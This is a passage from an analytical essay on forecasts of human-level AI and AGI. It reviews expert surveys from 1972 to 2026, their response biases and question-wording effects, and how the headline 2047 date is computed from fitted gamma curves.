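AI researchers can list the abilities that systems lack, but they can't list ideas that nobody has had, just as physicists couldn't before the discovery of fission. They can't tell how many ideas each ability needs until they have a system that works.

Comparing several experts' lists doesn't give a reliable count of the missing ideas. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch and seeing how many of them turn up in the next. If two experts each named four missing ideas and two of the ideas were the same, this method would give a total of 4 × 4 / 2 = 8. But researchers read the same papers and notice the same failures, so their lists overlap too much, and an idea that nobody can imagine yet won't be on any list. Both problems make the estimate too low. It could also be too high, because some gaps may close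 without a new idea, as the gap in language largely did.

The history of the field doesn't settle the number of missing breakthroughs either. The average wait is 50 years whether AGI needs five ideas in sequence that take ten years each on average, or one very hard idea that takes 50. The lack of AGI so far is unsurprising in either case, but the chance of success within ten years is 0.4% with five ideas and 18% with one.

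Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* raises the possibility that people will look back after AGI arrives and be unable to find any key insights that led to it. If progress came from long incremental work instead, k would have no clear value even in hindsight.

A forecaster who doesn't know how many ideas are missing should spread the probability over several numbers. Suppose the number is equally likely to be one, two, five or ten, and the ideas must be found one after another, with an average wait of ten years for each. The mean total wait is then 45 years, close to the 50 years for exactly five ideas. But the chance of finding them all within ten years is 22%, compared with 0.4% for exactly five, and nearly all of that 22% comes from the cases with one or two ideas. The middle 80% of outcomes also widens, from 24–80 years to 4–106 years. Uncertainty about the average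 wait would widen it further.

Careful forecasters give ranges about that wide, even those known for predicting early dates. A commenter on Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's 80% range for artificial superintelligence runs from 2027 to 2195, and Eli Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. Both work on the AI Futures forecasts.

These models can easily produce the survey date. If five ideas are sought in parallel, and each takes ten years to find on average and three more to absorb, the median wait is about 23 years. Counted from the survey of late 2023, that ends in 2047, the median Grace and colleagues found for HLMI. A single idea with an average wait of 34 years and no absorption time also gives 2047. The chance of success within ten years is about 3% with five ideas and 25% with one, but the median is the same, so it can't be used to infer how many breakthroughs the respondents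 thought were missing.

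## What surveys of AI researchers have found

The 2047 date comes from a line of surveys that began in 1972. The newest one with a date for human-level AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (spring 2026). It gives a median year of 2050 for AGI, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

More recent surveys have mostly made news for their findings on risk and policy. The institute's next round, published as *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covered catastrophes, cybercrime and regulation. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a November survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

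### LEAP's forecasts in spring 2026

The institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. It started with about 340 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Fewer than half of the experts were computer scientists or AI company staff, and the others included economists and policy researchers. Panelists get new questions roughly every month and explain their answers in writing. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three rounds.

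For the eighth round, in April and May 2026, the institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. An AI lawyer that did better work than nine in ten human lawyers at four times the price would pass, but it would fail the test for HLMI.

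Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did, and the medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI comes this century, so it is earlier than the date by which the experts' answers imply a 50% chance overall. If there is an 80% chance that AGI comes this century, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if so, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. By 2065 it is 60%. On a straight line between those two points, the chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This is a rough figure, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

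That is ten years later than the survey date for HLMI, even though LEAP's AGI should be easier to build, since it needs no robots and can cost more than a person. The difference may come from the economists and policy researchers on the panel. Requiring a majority to agree could also add years, since there was little agreement after OpenAI announced "the AGI era".

The same experts expected much faster progress on software. Their median year for a model that succeeds at 80% of eight-hour programming tasks was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. The experts' median forecasts for reliable day-long software work and AGI are therefore about 20 years apart, which only makes sense if a great deal else is still missing. What's missing could be new ideas, but it could just as well be slow, expensive engineering in the many occupations where nobody can check the work automatically.

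In LEAP's first round, panelists considered three scenarios for 2030, the most rapid of which had AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The institute at first reported the answers as probabilities, with 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the question was about what share of the panel would later choose each scenario, not how likely each scenario was. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but thought 23% of colleagues would call it rapid, would have given the same answer as one who thought rapid progress had a 23% chance. The 23% therefore shouldn't be read as the chance of superhuman AI by 2030, and the institute has since corrected its wording.

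The experts also disagree a lot with each other. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. The round that produced the 2050 date closed in May 2026, four months before GPT-6 Astra and six months before the Riemann proof, so it doesn't reflect either.

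### The surveys from 1972 to 2023

Donald Michie, a founder of British AI research, ran the first survey in 1972. He asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take for computers to show intelligence at adult human level, and gave them a few answers to choose from, the longest being more than 50 years. The median answer was 50 years, which pointed to 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

Forty years later, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two conferences about AGI, members of the Greek AI society, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Katja Grace and her colleagues started the AI Impacts series in 2016 with a survey of authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, now called NeurIPS and ICML. Ross Gruetzemacher's group surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in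 2018. Baobao Zhang's group surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors again in 2019, and AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022 and 2023.

| Survey | Who was asked | Answers (response rate) | Event | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | British and American computer scientists in or near AI | 67 (unknown) | Intelligence at adult human level | 2022 | 50 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Four groups of experts | 170 (31%) | Machines do most professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 | 27 |
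| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 352 (21%) | HLMI | 2061 | 45 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | People at three AI conferences | 165 (unknown) | Machines can do 99% of the tasks people are paid for | 2068 | 50 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 524 (17%), of whom 296 gave forecasts | Machines do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | 2060 | 41 |
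| AI Impacts, 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 (17%) | HLMI | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors from six leading conferences and journals | 2,778 (15%) | HLMI | 2047 | 24 |
| LEAP, 2026 | Standing panel | About 340 experts at launch | AGI, as LEAP defines it | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | 24 |

In most of these surveys before 2023, respondents expected human-level AI in 40 or 50 years, and that interval stayed the same for decades. Müller and Bostrom's 27 years is the exception, partly because of their definition and their respondents. They defined human-level AI as doing most professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply. The largest of their four groups, with 72 of the 170 answers, came from the AGI conferences, whose attendees presumably think AGI is a realistic prospect. That group's median was 2040, compared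 with 2050 for the 29 most-cited authors who replied.

Gruetzemacher's survey shows most clearly how much the last few tasks matter, because the same people answered for two thresholds. They gave even odds that machines could do 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50. HLMI requires every task except those where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, so its date may depend heavily on a small number of jobs that are very hard to automate.

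Each date also rests on fewer answers than the headline sample size, because AI Impacts kept the survey short by randomly assigning people to different questions. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) lists 259 answers on HLMI in 2016, 461 in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023. (It also gives the 2022 median as 2050, which must be a slip, since the 13-year shift it reports only works with 2060.) Only 774 people answered the question behind the 2116 date for FAOL. People weren't avoiding the hard questions, since on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

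AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but was still preparing the results in October 2025. The largest survey of AI researchers so far, from University College London, was mostly about attitudes. Tech Brew (2025) reports that the survey reached more than 4,200 researchers in the summer of 2024, and that 54% of them thought AI had more benefits than risks.

### Who answers

AI Impacts contacted 20,000 researchers in 2023, and about 17,000 didn't take part. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) doubted the value of a survey with a 15% response rate, especially since researchers who aren't worried about AI might not have opened it.

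AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is normal or good for a mailing of this size, and the University College London survey got 4%. AI Impacts wrote to each author individually, described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and offered payment. Its best evidence against a serious bias is that people who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else. That is reassuring about the risk figures, but it doesn't show whether people who forecast early dates were more or less likely to respond than people who forecast late ones.

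The forecast dates could move noticeably if the researchers who didn't reply hold different views from those who did. Suppose the 15% who replied put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 at 50%, and the rest would have put it at 40%. The figure for all 20,000 would then be 0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 40 = 41.5%, and the even-odds date would be several years later.

Grace and colleagues looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't answered and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. However, researchers who took their first degree in Asia responded at only 84% of the overall rate. They expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so their lower response rate makes the published date slightly too late. The regional difference was even larger in 2016, when Asian respondents gave a median of 30 years and North Americans gave 74.

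Selection probably matters more between surveys than within one. Epoch AI reports that half of the forecasters who answered a different survey, about AI progress in 2025, expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, using the same definition of HLMI. Most had some experience in AI, but usually five years or less, and three-quarters thought there was more than a one in ten chance of an extremely bad outcome. People who choose to fill in a survey of AI forecasts are likely to think that AI is moving fast.

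Researchers' views also vary with where they work. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Most expected AI to help with programming first, then take over parts of research, and finally run whole research projects. They disagreed about when this would happen, and the academics were more sceptical than the company staff about explosive growth afterwards. Surveys of conference authors reach many academics but can miss the people who train the largest models, who increasingly don't publish.

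It is unclear whether company staff or academics have more reliable opinions. Company staff see unreleased models and internal results, but they also have shares and careers that depend on rapid progress. Academics have less to gain from early forecasts but know less about the newest systems.

### The 13-year shift

The median forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in little more than a year. During the earlier period, researchers invented the transformer, OpenAI built GPT-3 and DeepMind largely solved protein structure prediction.

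| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two rounds, which is the natural explanation for the change, but a difference in who answered may also have contributed. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, so they could have made up at most 27% of the 2,778 who answered in 2023.

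The organisers had also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six. Grace and colleagues found that the added venues had no notable effect on opinion. But the researchers who publish in the original two venues also change over time. Half the 2023 respondents had worked in their main area of AI for five years or less, so many of them weren't in the field when the first survey ran in 2016. AI Impacts publishes the answers without names, so outsiders can't follow individuals from one round to the next.

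Most of a research field isn't replaced in a year or so, and it would be strange if ChatGPT had changed nobody's mind. So many researchers probably did shift to earlier dates, but the surveys can't show how many, or by how much.

Zhang's group is the only one of these that asked the same people for a date twice. In 2019 it resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, and their pooled median for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. There were too few of them for the change to be statistically significant, but their median had not moved earlier despite three years of good progress, including the arrival of the transformer. Researchers first contacted in 2019 gave much the same dates as the 2016 sample, so the median can stay steady between surveys even when the same people's forecasts change a fair amount.

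LEAP is better suited to detecting changes of opinion because it surveys the same panel repeatedly. The institute hadn't repeated a question before spring 2026, so there is no earlier AGI date for comparison, but it did ask again about AI's overall impact by 2040. Panelists rate this impact on the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The institute compared the answers that the same 264 experts and superforecasters gave nine months apart.

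The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. These changes are modest given that METR's 50% time horizon for the best models rose from about two hours to about 12 over the same period. People who have already written down a forecast and their reasons for it may be slow to change it.

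The 13-year shift also makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. In the 2022 survey, the pooled chance of HLMI was 10% by 2029 and 50% by 2060. A straight line between those points puts the chance by 2047 at 33%, and it was probably higher, because such curves usually flatten as they rise. In the 2023 survey, the chance by 2047 was 50%. Researchers therefore probably raised their probability for that year by at most about 17 percentage points, and the date for a 10% chance moved by only two years.

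Forecasts for specific tasks changed less. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in both years, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. On average, the forecast dates moved one year earlier, though 11 moved later. Since about a year had passed between the surveys, a task once expected in ten years was now expected in about eight, a drop of a fifth. The expected wait for HLMI fell by more than a third, from 37 years to 24.

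If researchers had reached their HLMI date by adding up the work that remained, we would expect that date and their forecasts for individual tasks to move more closely together. They may instead have taken ChatGPT as a sign that AI in general was closer than they had thought, without working out what it implied for each task. Or they may have expected ChatGPT's methods to carry over to jobs that weren't on the list of tasks, but nobody asked them which it was.

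### What researchers say about missing ideas

None of the surveys in the table asked respondents how many breakthroughs HLMI would need or how long each would take, but a few of their questions are closely related.

The best-known survey is from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, whose presidential panel published a report on the future of AI research in March 2025. According to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), 76% of the 475 researchers surveyed thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The respondents, about two-thirds of them academics and about a fifth corporate researchers, weren't a random sample of the field.

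The question behind the 76% was only about scaling, so the result doesn't prove that most researchers think AGI needs a breakthrough, though people often cite it that way. Someone who thinks current models need more reinforcement learning, better memory and much more work on tools could answer "unlikely" and still expect engineering to be enough. So could someone who thinks developers will run out of data or affordable chips. Voss mentions diminishing returns from hardware and a shortage of good training data as reasons for the doubts, and neither is a missing idea about intelligence.

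The panel didn't ask for a date either, and doubts about scaling don't imply a late date. Suppose the AAAI and AI Impacts respondents held similar views, and the 24% who didn't doubt scaling were all certain of HLMI by 2047. For the pooled probability to reach 50%, the other 76% would need to give it an average chance of 34%, because 0.24 × 100 + 0.76 × 34 ≈ 50. If the 24% were less certain, the others' average would have to be higher. So if the two groups' views are at all similar, people who doubt scaling must still think there is a substantial chance that something else will work within a couple of decades.

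The AAAI result is also dated. OpenAI's first reasoning model was six months old when the panel reported, and the best models then had time horizons of under an hour. Much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Respondents in 2024 or early 2025 might have counted that either as scaling a current approach or as adding a new one. The question would be more useful if the panel asked it again with those possibilities listed separately.

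In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers to estimate how much AI progress would have been lost over the previous decade if the world had had only half as much of some input. Grace and colleagues found that respondents expected the biggest loss from halving the fall in computing costs, and the smallest from halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms. The differences were fairly small, and respondents thought all five inputs mattered, including funding and training data. So many people answered 0% or 100% that some had probably misunderstood the question. The results are limited evidence that researchers don't see better algorithms as the main source of past progress. They are weaker evidence about the future, since a field can make a lot of progress by using more compute and then stall.

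Müller and Bostrom asked in 2012 and 2013 which lines of research would contribute most to human-level AI, and let people choose several. Cognitive science was the most popular answer, at 48%. Artificial neural networks got 40% and large datasets 36%. Around the same time, AlexNet used both to win the ImageNet contest. About a third of respondents chose methods that were "currently completely unknown".

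Many of those experts therefore thought new ideas were needed, yet their median date was 2040, earlier than in any of the later surveys. Most didn't choose neural networks as a likely source of progress, though neural networks have since produced nearly all the advances that make people think AGI might be close.

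## How survey answers become a mid-century date

Grace and colleagues calculated the 2047 date from 1,714 people's answers about HLMI, each of which consisted of three numbers. Rather than average dates that researchers named, they fitted a curve to each person's numbers and combined the curves. The date depends far more on how they worded the question than on how they fitted and combined the curves.

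### From three numbers to a date

People who got the fixed-probabilities question wrote the number of years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and people who got the fixed-years question wrote its chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. (The questions about jobs used 50 years instead of 40. That difference was a mistake in the 2016 survey, and the organisers kept it so that later results would be comparable.)

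The organisers then dropped about 8% of the roughly 17,800 sets of answers about timing, mostly because people had left out a number or had given probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible. They recorded answers of "never" as 100 million years.

Next, they fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Gamma distributions are a family of curves for waiting times, defined by two numbers, one for shape and one for scale. The fitting program searches for the pair that minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the person's probabilities and the curve's. The organisers then averaged the curves' heights in each year, weighting every respondent equally, and reported the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

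Three invented respondents show what the averaging does. Their gamma curves all have the same shape, so each person's chance that HLMI has arrived after t years is

1 − (1 + t/θ) × e^(−t/θ)

where θ is the scale. It is 6 years for the early respondent, 12 for the middle one and 120 for the very late one.

| | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
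| Early respondent | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Middle respondent | 6 | 20 | 47 |
| Very late respondent | 64 | 201 | 467 |
| Average of the three curves | 5 | 23.5 | 293 |

After 23.5 years, the early respondent's curve is at 90%, the middle one's is at 58% and the very late one's is at 2%, so the average is 50%. The median time for the three curves to reach 50% is only 20 years. The pooled date is later because the very late respondent adds almost nothing to the average, so the other two have to average about 75% to bring it to 50%.

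The two methods also give different results when respondents change their minds. If the early respondent's 50% date moves from 10 years to 15, the median of the three dates stays at 20, but the pooled date moves to 27.5. If the very late respondent switches to "never", the pooled 50% date moves by only about five months, but the average curve can no longer rise above 67%. A pooled median therefore contains very little information about how strong the sceptics' doubts are.

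In the real data, averaging moved the date the other way, making it earlier. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis for AI Impacts, reports that the median answer to the fixed-probabilities question was a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. The average of those respondents' curves reaches 50% after 17 years.

Averaging the years would give a useless date. Adamczewski's mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI is 457,000 years. Four answers of "never" among the 875 people asked would produce that figure. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem with its own panel by first asking whether AGI will arrive this century, and then when.

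### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The two versions of the question are logically equivalent. Somebody who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should give an answer that matches that belief, whether the question fixes the number of years or the probability. Because the organisers assigned the versions at random, any large difference between the two groups' answers comes from the wording.

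In 2023, the pooled curve reached 50% after 17 years for people who got fixed probabilities and after 34 years for people who got fixed years. Using only one version of the question would have put the headline date at about 2040 or about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines answers from two groups of similar researchers who got different versions.

The simple median answers show the same effect without curve fitting. The 2016 figures come from Grace's *Some survey results!* (2017), and the 2023 figures from Adamczewski.

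| What respondents had to estimate | Median answer, 2016 | Median answer, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 40 years | 20 years |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 30% | 50% |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 90 years | 70 years |
| Chance of FAOL within 20 years | 0.01% | 2% |
| Chance of FAOL within 50 years | 3% | 10% |

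The effect isn't limited to HLMI. For retail sales jobs, the median respondent to the fixed-years question gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2043. Among respondents who were instead asked for the year with a 50% chance, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. Grace also found the effect among paid online workers when she tested the questions before the 2016 survey.

Psychologists had already documented in other forecasts that two versions of a question can get different answers, but Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, found no clear guidance on which version gives more accurate ones. They averaged the two, and every later round of the survey has done the same. Averaging is reasonable without such guidance, but a different mix of the two versions would have produced a different date.

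Nobody has established why the versions differ. One possible explanation, which the surveys didn't test, is that people stay close to the numbers in front of them. A researcher who sees "10 years, 20 years, 40 years" may take 40 years as a normal time to wait. A researcher who is asked for the year with a 10% chance may start with the earliest date that seems reasonable, then add years to it to get the other two dates.

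Where respondents were educated made more difference to the 2016 answers than the question's wording did. In a regression that also included region, citations, seniority and gender, people asked the fixed-probabilities version gave median dates about 29% closer than people asked the other version. The gap between respondents educated in North America and in Asia was nearly threefold.

### Tasks and occupations

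The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger, at 69 years in the 2023 survey. It was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022, so it isn't the result of one unusual sample. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they suggest several possible explanations.

One possible explanation, though a poor one, is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents who expected a war or a collapse to halt research should therefore have given later dates for FAOL. But on average, respondents put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 34.7% and the chance of FAOL at 12.3%. For the condition alone to account for that difference, they would have to see about a 65% chance of a disruption that stops AI progress within 20 years, and few people are that pessimistic.

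Respondents may also have read the FAOL question as being about adoption. A hospital, for example, might keep human surgeons for decades after machines could replace them. The question included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption", but Grace and colleagues suspect from their tests of the questions that some respondents ignored it. The surveys didn't measure how many did.

People may also think of physical work when they read "occupations" and of mental work when they read "tasks", but the written answers count somewhat against this. Before the FAOL question, respondents named an existing job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Computer and mathematical jobs, the respondents' own field, came top with 91 answers, followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and the arts and media (39). Building and repair work wasn't in the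 top five.

The order of the questions could well be the main cause. Everyone who answered about FAOL had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then when they could do the job the respondent expected to be automated last. To be consistent, respondents couldn't date FAOL earlier than the latest of those estimates. People who answered about HLMI weren't asked about specific jobs first, and may have pictured a typical task instead of the hardest one.

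The task forecasts provide some support for this. In 2023, the pooled answers implied a 50% chance that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. They implied the same chance of HLMI within 24 years, although machines that can do every task must be able to solve such a problem. The respondents who answered the mathematics question, about 250 people, were chosen at random, so their views should be similar to those of the larger group that answered about HLMI. Many respondents to the HLMI question seem not to have been thinking about the hardest tasks.

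An experiment could test the idea by giving some people the list of jobs before the HLMI question and others the FAOL question without a list. The surveys always kept the list and the FAOL question together, so their data can't separate the effects of the two. The 2047 date is too early by respondents' own standards if they forget the hard cases when they think about HLMI, and 2116 is too late if the list makes them dwell on those cases too much.

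The exact definition of the event may matter less than the questions around it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that set a lower bar than HLMI, accepting machines that could do "almost every task". The median date was still 2060, only a year earlier than in the 2016 survey. If respondents were picturing the remaining work in any detail, we would expect a lower bar to bring the date forward by more than that.

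### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski rebuilt the analysis of the 2023 data from scratch and changed one choice at a time. He found that the type of curve hardly affects the pooled result, though some individual curves fit very badly.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, raising the odds from 9:1 to roughly 7,000:1. The fitting method measures error only as the difference in probability, so it treats a miss from 90% to 99.98% as no worse than one from 50% to 60%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

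He tried a fitting method that penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, and then flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. Neither changed the pooled curve much. Most of the original fits were acceptable, although he says he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones made so little difference.

The method of pooling matters more. Adamczewski replaced the average of the curves with their median, so that the pooled chance for each year is the middle respondent's. This lowers the chances in the early years and raises them in the late ones, so the forecast looks more certain, but it barely changes the year when the curve for HLMI reaches 50%. The same pattern appears with the invented respondents, where median pooling would return the middle person's curve. That curve reaches 90% after 47 years, while the averaged curve takes 293.

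Many statisticians would prefer a third method, which averages odds instead of probabilities. Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. The ordinary average is 5.5%, and it only falls to 5.05% if the second person lowers their answer tenfold to 0.1%. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability that falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%, so it better reflects the second person's extra confidence. But this method doesn't work for this survey, because many people answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single zero can make the whole result zero.

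Treating HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of the same question had by far the largest effect on the 50% date. Adamczewski pooled the answers to both with equal weight.

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, flexible curves, median pooling | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

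(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL where the published figure is 2116.)

The 2073 date is hard to interpret. If the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates comes from the order of the questions, an equal mixture of the two sets of answers is no more likely to be right than either one. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that combining them is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is a better way to pool. But his result shows that the survey gives a mid-century date only if one leaves out the FAOL answers, as most people do. He looked at 20 academic works that cite the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

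His other recommendation, to show how much respondents disagree, is easier to accept. On the combined question, the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, the answers cluster near 0% and near 100%, with few in between. The published graphs include a narrow band around the average curve, but it shows only how precisely the survey measured the average. With more respondents, the band would get narrower even if they disagreed just as much.

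Researchers seem only partly aware of this disagreement. In 2023, 44% of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, and only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot".

### Who answers, and on what condition

Since the mathematics changes the date so little, the remaining doubts are about who responded. Grace and colleagues tried to limit bias by paying people to take part. In a pilot for the 2023 survey, they offered $50 to about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another 1,000. The group offered money responded at a much higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone. This should have brought in people with no particular interest in the subject.

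They then looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the mailing list. The other main difference was the lower response from researchers in Asia.

The 2016 survey had a similar pattern. Its respondents had been in the field for an average of 8.6 years, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents, and had fewer citations.

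These differences would bias the date only if the missing groups expected HLMI at a different time. The 2023 analysis found no significant relationship between the dates people gave and their citations or years in the field. However, it had citation counts for only about 230 of the people who answered the HLMI question, so it could easily have missed a difference of several years. It also covers only people who responded, and senior researchers who ignore surveys about the future of AI may differ from those who answer them.

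The questions may have put some people off. In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 (15%) left without answering anything. They could see the first three pages before having to answer a question. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link for explaining why. Only 12 used it, and two said they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such research to have. Twelve responses are far too few to estimate how common that attitude is.

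The forecast assumes that science continues without major disruption, which makes the date somewhat earlier than it would be in an unconditional forecast. If there is a 10% chance that a war or some other disaster permanently stops AI research before 2047, the overall chance of HLMI by 2047 is 45% instead of 50%. To reach 50% overall, the conditional chance has to be about 56%, which takes up to 12 more years according to the HLMI dates in Adamczewski's table.

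Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counts as a disruption. A nuclear war obviously counts, but an international agreement to pause AI development or a blockade that cut off advanced chips might not. Two people with the same expectations could give different dates because they excluded different events.

### What respondents reason from

The surveys contain only indirect evidence about how people chose their dates. Most respondents can't have done much calculation. The organisers estimated that the 2023 survey took 16 minutes, and only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. In the introduction to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts told people, "Please just give us your current best guesses."

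The questions on the causes of progress come closest to the subject of missing ideas. AI Impacts published the median answers for 2022.

| Change to the previous decade | Median estimate of progress lost |
|---|---|
| Computing costs fall fivefold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Half as much work on training data | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |

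The question on algorithms invited respondents to imagine "conceptual insights being half as frequent". So the typical respondent in 2022 thought that halving the supply of ideas would have halved progress. By 2023, algorithms had fallen to the bottom of the list, alongside researcher effort. Much larger language models had impressed many people over the preceding year, but the surveys don't show whether this caused the change.

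The numbers are hard to interpret as shares of the credit. If the contributions of the five inputs added up, halving all of them would halve progress, and the separate losses could total no more than about 50%, but the medians total 220%. Some of the excess comes from overlap, since funding pays for both researchers and chips. Respondents may also think that each input is of little use without the others. That would fit the history of backpropagation, which needed data and fast chips that only became available decades later.

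Respondents gave a low figure for researcher effort: they thought that a field with half the people would still have made three-quarters of the progress. If they are right, doubling the number of researchers would shorten the wait for missing ideas by much less than half.

Other survey questions make it possible to project a date from the progress respondents had seen themselves. Respondents said which area of AI they had worked in longest, how long they had worked in it, and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. If an area covered a quarter of the distance in five years, the rest would take another 15 at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years people gave for HLMI when asked directly and far below the 93 years for FAOL.

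This is weak evidence that people reach their HLMI dates by projecting recent progress forward. The median respondent had worked in the area for only five years, so the projections are based on short periods. Most people also said progress had been faster in the second half of that time, which would make the true dates earlier. It isn't clear how many areas have to reach human level before machines can do everything. Grace and colleagues point out that one very successful method could automate all tasks while most other methods were still far from human level.

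Respondents' written reasons for their dates would be much better evidence. More than half of the 344 columns in Grace's spreadsheet for the 2016 survey were for written answers, and that survey included a question about why people disagree on timing. AI Impacts also had test respondents talk through their thinking as they answered, but used those sessions to improve the questions. The papers on the 2016 and 2023 surveys don't tally respondents' reasons for their dates. The 2023 paper categorizes only the written answers about the last job to be automated.

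No survey shows that respondents reached the mid-century date by counting missing breakthroughs, and the AI Impacts surveys had no question asking for such a count. Some respondents may well have reasoned that way, but a group that had counted with any care should have given similar dates for HLMI and FAOL, because machines would need nearly the same ideas for both.

The fitted curves are not good evidence of how many breakthroughs researchers think are missing, because respondents never saw the curves and, as Adamczewski notes, the organisers never justified using a gamma distribution. A count can still be calculated from them. A gamma curve with a shape of 2 also describes the wait for two ideas that researchers must find one after the other, if each has the same average waiting time, and a shape of 5 describes the wait for five. The median answers to the fixed-probabilities question in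 2023 were 5, 20 and 50 years, and a gamma curve with a shape of about 1.5 fits them well. Taken literally, this would mean that the typical researcher thinks one and a half breakthroughs are missing and that each takes about 17 years.

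## How the forecasts have fared and where other forecasters differ

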